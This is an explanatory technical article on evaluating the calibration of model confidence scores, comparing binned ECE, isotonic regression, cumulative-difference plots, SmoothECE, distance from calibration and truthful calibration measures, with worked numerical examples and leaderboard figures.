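Humanity's Last Exam lists the fixed prompt as a limitation. An alternative is to ask the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. Earlier work found this method better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but it would take about 100 times as much computing.

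### Falling errors on the leaderboard

In August 2025 the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 25.3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 50%. By December 2026 the top model on the Scale Labs leaderboard got 54.8% right, with an error of 39%. The leaderboard then listed a calibration error for 53 of its 55 entries.

| Accuracy | Entries | Average accuracy | Average RMS error |
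|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9% |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5% |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5% |

The more accurate models have much lower errors, but between the first group and the last, the error falls by the same 35 points that accuracy rises. A model that stated 86% confidence for every answer would show the same pattern. Its error would be about 80% when it got 6% of the questions right and about 45% when it got 41% right, although nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

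The formula above gives random confidences their lowest error, 29%, at an accuracy near 50%. Only one of the 11 entries above 30% accuracy has a lower error than random confidences would give. It is also the only entry on the leaderboard with an error below o3's 34%.

That entry has an accuracy of 46.50% and an error of 20%, while the entry just below it has an accuracy of 46.44% and an error of 51%. Accuracy can't explain this difference, so the two models must have stated their confidence very differently. But the lower error doesn't prove that the first model is better at recognising its mistakes. A model with the same accuracy that stated 46% or 47% for every answer would have an error of about 5%, from chance alone. If it instead stated 100% for every right answer and 40% for every wrong one, its confidence would identify every mistake, but its error would be 29%.

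Yang and colleagues' results show the same problem at the other end of the scale. The judges accepted only about 2% of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8, and the model's calibration errors were between 1.7% and 2.5%, about what a perfectly calibrated model would score by chance with nine runs. Yang and colleagues warn that low errors don't show that a model can pick out its rare successes, and they recommend adding reliability diagrams and Brier scores. The Scale Labs leaderboard has neither and doesn't list average confidence.

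Errors in the answer key will matter more as accuracy rises. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with about 15% of the public answers. If all of those were wrong, a model that was always right and always certain would have a calibration error of about 15%. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated version of the test, which includes corrections from outside experts and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. If a model gets fewer of the new questions right but states the same confidence, its calibration error will go up.

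## Calibration plots and measures without fixed bins

The calibration errors reported for Humanity's Last Exam depend on the bin size, the order of tied answers and whether the code counts the last bin. Several plots and scores avoid some of these choices by setting the bins from the data, adding up the errors one answer at a time, or replacing bins with overlapping averages. Each method handles unevenly spread confidences differently, and each has drawbacks.

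### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed their method because an ordinary reliability diagram can change shape after a tiny change in its bins. In one of their examples, the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey produce drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. Equal-count bins were also unstable, usually because several identical forecasts fell on a bin boundary.

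Their approach, called CORP, uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may rise or stay level but never fall. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best such curve:

1. Sort the answers by confidence and make one group for each distinct value.
2. Go through the groups from the lowest confidence to the highest and compare each group's accuracy with that of the group before it.
3. If the accuracy has fallen, merge the two groups and use their combined accuracy.
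4. Compare the merged group with the one before it, and keep merging until the accuracy no longer falls anywhere.

In the invented data, accuracy is 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 at confidences of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Accuracy keeps rising across all eight stated confidences, so the algorithm merges none of them and the plot has one point at each.

Now suppose the model had got all five answers at 0.10 right. An ordinary plot would have a point near the top left corner, at (0.10, 1.00). Accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.50 in the next group, so the algorithm merges the two groups, which gives 10 right answers out of 15, or 0.667. That is still above the 0.60 of the next group, so the algorithm merges those 25 answers too and gets 25 out of 40, or 0.625. The next accuracy is higher, at 0.688, so the merging stops. The three points now lie on a horizontal line at 0.625. In effect, the algorithm has used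 the data to form a single bin from 0.10 to 0.50.

If every confidence is different, each group starts with one answer and an accuracy of 0 or 1, so only merging can produce accuracies in between. At Niamey, the leading European weather model gave probabilities in steps of 1/52. The algorithm merged its forecasts from 17% to 38% into one group, in which it rained 12.5% of the time, and those from 40% to 81% into another, in which it rained 48.1% of the time.

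Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with 5, 10 and 50 fixed bins and with several numbers of equal-count bins, in simulations where they knew the true curve. CORP's estimates were the closest at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the forecasts were unevenly spread over many values. The simulated forecasters were perfectly calibrated, so the true accuracy always rose with confidence, which favors CORP. When the true curve was nearly flat, a very small number of bins did slightly better.

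CORP also gives a miscalibration score, the amount by which the Brier score would improve if the fitted curve replaced the original forecasts. For the European model at Niamey, it was 0.066 out of a Brier score of 0.266. A constant forecast of the average rain frequency would have scored better, at 0.244. For the invented data, the miscalibration score is 0.0035. Its square root, 0.059, equals the RMS calibration error with one group per stated value, as it does whenever accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. The score therefore contains the same chance error as that RMS figure.

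The algorithm also merges sparse groups only when their accuracy falls as confidence rises. In the invented data, the accuracy of the three sparse groups happens to rise with confidence, so CORP plots them where an ordinary diagram would, and a reader still needs the consistency bands to see how noisy they are. The ends of the curve can be noisy too. If the least confident answer in a data set is wrong and no other answer shares its confidence, the curve starts at 0 because of that one answer.

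The method's main assumption is that accuracy rises with confidence. Suppose a model gives equally many answers at 0.90 and 0.95 but gets 95% of the first group right and only 85% of the second. CORP draws both at 0.90, so the model seems calibrated at 0.90 and overconfident by 0.05 at 0.95. In fact, it is underconfident by 0.05 at 0.90 and overconfident by 0.10 at 0.95. Silva Filho and colleagues warn in *Classifier Calibration* that isotonic regression gives sub-optimal results in such cases. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), any violation of the assumption appears in the diagram as a horizontal segment and indicates a lack of reliability. But noise also produces horizontal segments, so a reader can't tell from the segment alone that accuracy falls.

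### Cumulative differences

Another approach gives up on estimating accuracy at each confidence and adds up the errors instead. Tygert described it in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, and Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, compared it with binned scores. The evaluator sorts the $n$ answers by confidence and, after each answer, computes the running sum

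$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - p_i),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_i$ is its confidence. The plot shows $C_k$ against $k/n$, the share of answers counted so far. A right answer moves the line up by $(1-p_i)/n$ and a wrong one moves it down by $p_i/n$. If the model is calibrated, these movements balance and the line stays close to zero. If the model is overconfident over some range, the line slopes downwards there, and the slope equals the average calibration gap.

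| Bin | Share of the horizontal axis | Right answers minus expected | Running sum at the end of the bin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | +1.5 | +0.0015 | +0.30 |
| B | 1% | +2.0 | +0.0035 | +0.20 |
| C | 2.5% | +2.5 | +0.0060 | +0.10 |
| D | 16% | −6.4 | −0.0004 | −0.04 |
| E | 80% | −32.0 | −0.0324 | −0.04 |

Bins A, B and C cover 60% of the horizontal axis in an ordinary reliability diagram but only 4% in this plot. The line rises briefly at the far left and then falls across almost the whole plot, which makes it easy to see that the model is overconfident on nearly all its answers.

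Two numbers summarize the plot. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the line's largest distance from zero, here 0.032. The Kuiper statistic is the line's highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting point at zero, here 0.0060 + 0.0324 = 0.038. It also equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of confidences. Here that range is bins D and E, where the model got 38.4 fewer answers right than its confidences implied. Neither number changes if the table lists the eight stated values separately instead of grouping them into five bins.

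Chance alone moves the end of a calibrated model's line by a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues draw a triangle of height $4\sigma_n$ at the left of each plot to show the scale of the noise. In large samples, a calibrated model's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic averages $1.25\sigma_n$ and its Kuiper statistic $1.60\sigma_n$. Tygert's *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) covers significance tests for both, including when some answers count more than others.

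For the invented data, $\sigma_n$ is 0.0084 if each answer gets its bin's average confidence. A calibrated model would reach the observed Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic about once in 4,500 tries, the observed Kuiper statistic about once in 50,000, and the observed RMS calibration error about once in 100. The cumulative statistics are more sensitive here because the sparse bins add little noise to a sum in which every answer counts once.

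Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also used the cumulative plot to test an 18-layer network on 1.28 million ImageNet images. It showed that the network was well calibrated on the third of the images where its confidence was 0.97 or more. An ordinary diagram plots all of these in the last 3% of the horizontal axis. The binned errors were fairly stable from 8 bins to 1,024 for all the images together, but varied enormously with the number of bins for single categories of about 1,300 images.

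Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues concluded that binned errors are "unreliable and largely unusable", but their formula weights each bin by its width instead of its population. On the invented data with five equal-width bins, it gives the equally weighted average of 0.136, not the usual ECE of 0.044. They also kept 16 answers per bin in one simulation while the sample grew, so the noise never shrank, and the binned scores could barely distinguish calibrated data from miscalibrated data. Noise would also keep a population-weighted score from falling to zero in that setting, but evaluators don't have to add bins that fast. Their argument about regulation is stronger, because an analyst can choose bins that give a flattering score, while the cumulative statistics require no such choice.

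The cumulative statistics can miss errors that change direction often. If a model's answers fall into ten equal groups, alternately underconfident and overconfident by 0.10, the ECE with one bin per group is 0.10 but the Kuiper statistic is only 0.01. The order of answers with tied confidences also affects the result. If the file lists wrong answers first, the line for the model that always states 0.87 falls to −0.113 before returning to zero, so Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put tied answers in random order. The plot is also harder to read for someone used to reliability diagrams, since the horizontal axis counts answers and the confidences need separate labels. The choice of measure may matter little when comparing recalibration methods, since Lane reports that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error and other measures ranked the best methods similarly.

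### The distance from calibration

Theorists have a different objection to the ECE, which would remain even with unlimited data. Take the model that always states 0.87 and has a calibration error of 0. Now raise its confidence to 0.871 on the answers it got right and lower it to 0.869 on those it got wrong. The model is now always right at 0.871 and always wrong at 0.869, so its exact calibration error is

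$$0.87 \times 0.129 + 0.13 \times 0.869 = 0.225.$$

The score jumped from 0 to 0.225, although no confidence changed by more than 0.001. CORP's miscalibration score jumped in the same way, from 0 to 0.113.

In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed measuring a model's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to its confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. For the altered model this distance is at most 0.001, because returning every confidence to 0.87 would calibrate it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that if the predictions change by a small amount, the distance changes by no more than that amount.

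For the invented model, the distance lies between 0.032 and 0.048. A calibrated model's average confidence must equal its accuracy, so the confidences have to move by at least 0.032 on average. Moving each stated value to its observed accuracy would calibrate the model with an average change of 0.048, which is the ECE with one group per value.

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding the exact calibration distance is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. The number of examples needed to estimate the distance also grows with the number of possible inputs. Researchers therefore use approximations. Błasiok and colleagues call a measure consistent if it is small exactly when the distance is small, and they identified three consistent measures that are practical to estimate. One of them, the smooth calibration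 error, multiplies each answer's error by a weight that can change only gradually with confidence, and takes the largest total that any such weighting gives.

### Kernel smoothing

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, wanted a consistent measure that readers could also see in a plot. They suspected that this visual link was part of the reason why the binned ECE had remained so popular. Their method replaces bins with bell curves. It spreads each answer's error, $y_i - p_i$, over nearby confidences and then adds up the size of what remains:

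$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right| dt.$$

Here $K_\sigma(t,p_i)$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $p_i$. Any part that would fall below 0 or above 1 folds back inside, so answers with confidence near 1 keep their full weight.

The score falls or stays the same as the curves get wider, because more errors of opposite sign overlap and cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width at which the score equals the width, and they call that value SmoothECE, so the evaluator has no setting to adjust. Models with worse calibration get wider curves.

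In the altered model, the positive errors at 0.871 and the negative errors at 0.869 overlap almost completely, and SmoothECE is only about 0.013. The table compares the scores, with tied answers kept together.

| Model | Exact calibration error | SmoothECE | Kuiper statistic | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.871 if right, 0.869 if wrong | 0.225 | 0.013 | 0.113 | at most 0.001 |
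| Invented model | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.032 to 0.048 |

For the invented model, a smoothing width of 0.044 blends the answers at 0.90 and 0.95. The two extra correct answers at 0.90 offset part of the nearby shortfall, as they did in bin E, so SmoothECE equals the five-bin ECE.

Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that SmoothECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. These bounds are loose, so a SmoothECE of 0.044 could correspond to a distance as small as 0.0005 or as large as 0.09.

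The matching diagram plots a weighted average of the outcomes around each confidence. The line is thick where the model made many predictions and thin where it made few, and shading shows the uncertainty. This suits unevenly spread confidences, because a reader doesn't need a separate histogram to see that the left end of the line rests on little data. The estimate there is still noisy, because around a confidence of 0.20 the invented model's line would depend almost entirely on the 15 answers at 0.10 and 0.30.

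The smoothed line can also mislead when a model states its confidence as a percentage, because the model may use only a few values. If a calibrated model always states 0.87, every point on the line averages the same outcomes, so the line is flat at 0.87. The model then looks underconfident to the left of 0.87 and overconfident to the right. The score doesn't have this problem, because it smooths the errors instead of the outcomes. For a model whose answers cluster on 90, 95 and 100, a plain point at each value is easier to interpret.

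*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), which proposes an alternative diagram, criticises SmoothECE plots for leaving out sharpness, the quality that distinguishes an informative model from one that always predicts the average. This omission made it hard to compare two recalibration methods. Memory limits also restricted the plot to a sample of 5,000 test cases.

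### A defence of binned scores

The calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.225 only if 0.869 and 0.871 are scored as separate groups. A binned ECE with a single bin from 0.8 to 1 gives the altered model a score of 0.0007. A binned ECE would jump only if a bin boundary fell between the two values.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) tested whether such jumps matter for real models. It describes when the ECE jumps and introduces a continuous alternative, which adds random noise to a model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. On pre-trained image classifiers, the ordinary binned ECE closely tracked the continuous version, so the jumps may be avoidable in practice. The experiments were small, and image classifiers produce confidences with many decimals and no large groups of ties. Still, the altered model is artificial, and it would be very unusual for a real model's confidences to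 separate right answers from wrong ones so perfectly.

Outside machine learning benchmarks, *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) shows both kinds of diagram for a statistical method, and they mostly agree. Smoothing seems to matter more for proofs and fine comparisons than for detecting a large calibration gap.

### Testing each prediction when outcomes are rare

Absolute gaps can be misleading when the event is rare, as in fraud detection. If a model predicts 0.49 and the event happens 50% of the time, the gap is 0.01. If it predicts 0.0001 and the event happens 1% of the time, the gap is 0.0099, although the prediction is too low by a factor of 100. To address this, *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) proposed the test-based calibration error, which is the percentage of predictions that are statistically incompatible with the outcomes in their bin.

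In the invented data, a test at the 5% significance level rejects confidences of 0.95 and 1.00 in bin E, where 736 of 800 answers are right, but does not reject 0.90. It rejects no confidence in the other four bins. The rejected confidences belong to 640 of the 1,000 answers, so the test-based error is 64%. The sparse bins add nothing to this error because a few answers can seldom rule out a confidence.

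Matsubara and colleagues trained a simple model on simulated data in which the event happened 1% of the time, then tested it on data in which it never happened. Its ECE was 0.0094, which wrongly makes it look better calibrated than a well-calibrated model on balanced data, whose ECE was 0.0138. The test-based errors were 95.5% for the first model and 7.3% for the second. On a real data set of web pages, five kinds of model had ECEs between 0.004 and 0.023, which look excellent, but their test-based errors were between 40% and nearly 100%.

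The method still needs bins. Matsubara and colleagues build them with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm but require each to hold between 5% and 20% of the data, which gives 5 to 20 bins. These limits prevent tiny bins, but because of them accuracy may sometimes fall from one bin to the next.

A more serious drawback is that the score depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads its confidences evenly from 0.9 to 1 and they all share one bin, with an accuracy of 0.95. With enough answers, the test will reject a confidence of 0.93, although the model is right 93% of the time when it states 0.93. Because the bins don't narrow as the data grow, a calibrated model's score can climb towards 100%. This may partly explain the results on 50,000 ImageNet images, where networks with ECEs of 0.007 or less had test-based errors between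 16% and 43%. The measure is most useful alongside the ECE when events are rare, because a small ECE could then mean either good calibration or just small probabilities.

### What current evaluations use

Most language-model evaluations still use bins. Humanity's Last Exam and TCSAlgBench use equal-count bins, and ConfidenceBench uses ten equal-width bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran noted in 2023 that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also used binned diagrams.

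Kernel smoothing has seen some use. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which studies whether language models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, draws its diagrams with relplot, the Python package that Błasiok and Nakkiran released. The diagrams also have a cross at the average confidence and accuracy, and separate histograms for right and wrong answers. But the paper fixes the width of the bell curves at 0.05 instead of letting the package choose, and its histograms have 15 equal-width bins. A new benchmark that switched measures would lose the comparison with older results, which is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools, since software is also available for the other methods, including an R package for CORP.

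### Measures that reward honesty

Publishing a calibration score gives developers a reason to lower it. A measure is truthful if forecasters can't expect a better score by announcing something other than what they believe. The ECE is not truthful. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 40% on 50 days and 60% on 50 others. Announcing those numbers gives an expected squared RMS calibration error of 0.0048 from chance alone. Announcing 50% every day puts all the days in one group and halves the expected error to 0.0024, even though the forecasts are less useful.

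*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) found that none of the existing measures it examined was truthful while also meeting other basic requirements. For some of them, an honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's barely grows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the exact ECE, the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error and a version of the distance from calibration are not truthful. Under all four, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never gives a worse score, whatever the outcomes, so smoothing or removing the bins doesn't make these measures truthful.

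One remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts. A forecaster who tries to offset early errors with later forecasts then gains less, because some of the later forecasts are left out. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes this version as approximately truthful, meaning that honest forecasting gives an error at most a limited amount above the lowest achievable. It also reports that U-calibration, a measure based on the losses of people who act on forecasts, is not truthful. A developer could lower a language model's calibration error by training it to state its average accuracy every time, which is another reason to report the Brier score as well.

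### Measures that can be checked and acted on

Rossellini and colleagues set two other requirements. A measure is testable if a sample of data can show that a model's error is below some limit, and actionable if a low error guarantees that people who rely on the model's probabilities will not lose much. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. If the altered model instead stated 0.869 when it is right and 0.871 when it is wrong, its distance would still be at most 0.001, but someone who accepted only answers above 0.87 would accept all 130 wrong answers and reject all 870 right ones.

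The ECE has the opposite problem. A low value protects users, but data can establish that it is low only for models whose outputs take a limited set of values. Rossellini and colleagues proposed the cutoff calibration error, which is the largest total error over any interval of confidences and meets both requirements. The Kuiper statistic estimates this error and is 0.038 in the invented data, so the number of right answers in any range of confidences a user decides to trust is within about 38 per 1,000 questions of what the confidences implied.

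The guarantee covers users who apply a simple cutoff. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) considers users who respond to the probabilities in more complicated ways, and shows that protecting them requires raising the cutoff error to a power of at most 2/3. The estimation error of the result shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers instead of the square root, so a tenfold gain in precision would take 1,000 times as many answers instead of 100 times as many. The paper proposes a smoothed measure of decision loss that avoids most of this increase, is consistent with the distance from calibration and can't jump when predictions change slightly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* also presents its own measure, rankECE, as both testable and actionable.

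Much of this difficulty disappears when a language model states its confidence in whole percentages, because the ECE is then testable. An evaluator can group the answers by stated value, without bins, smoothing or assumptions about the shape of the curve.
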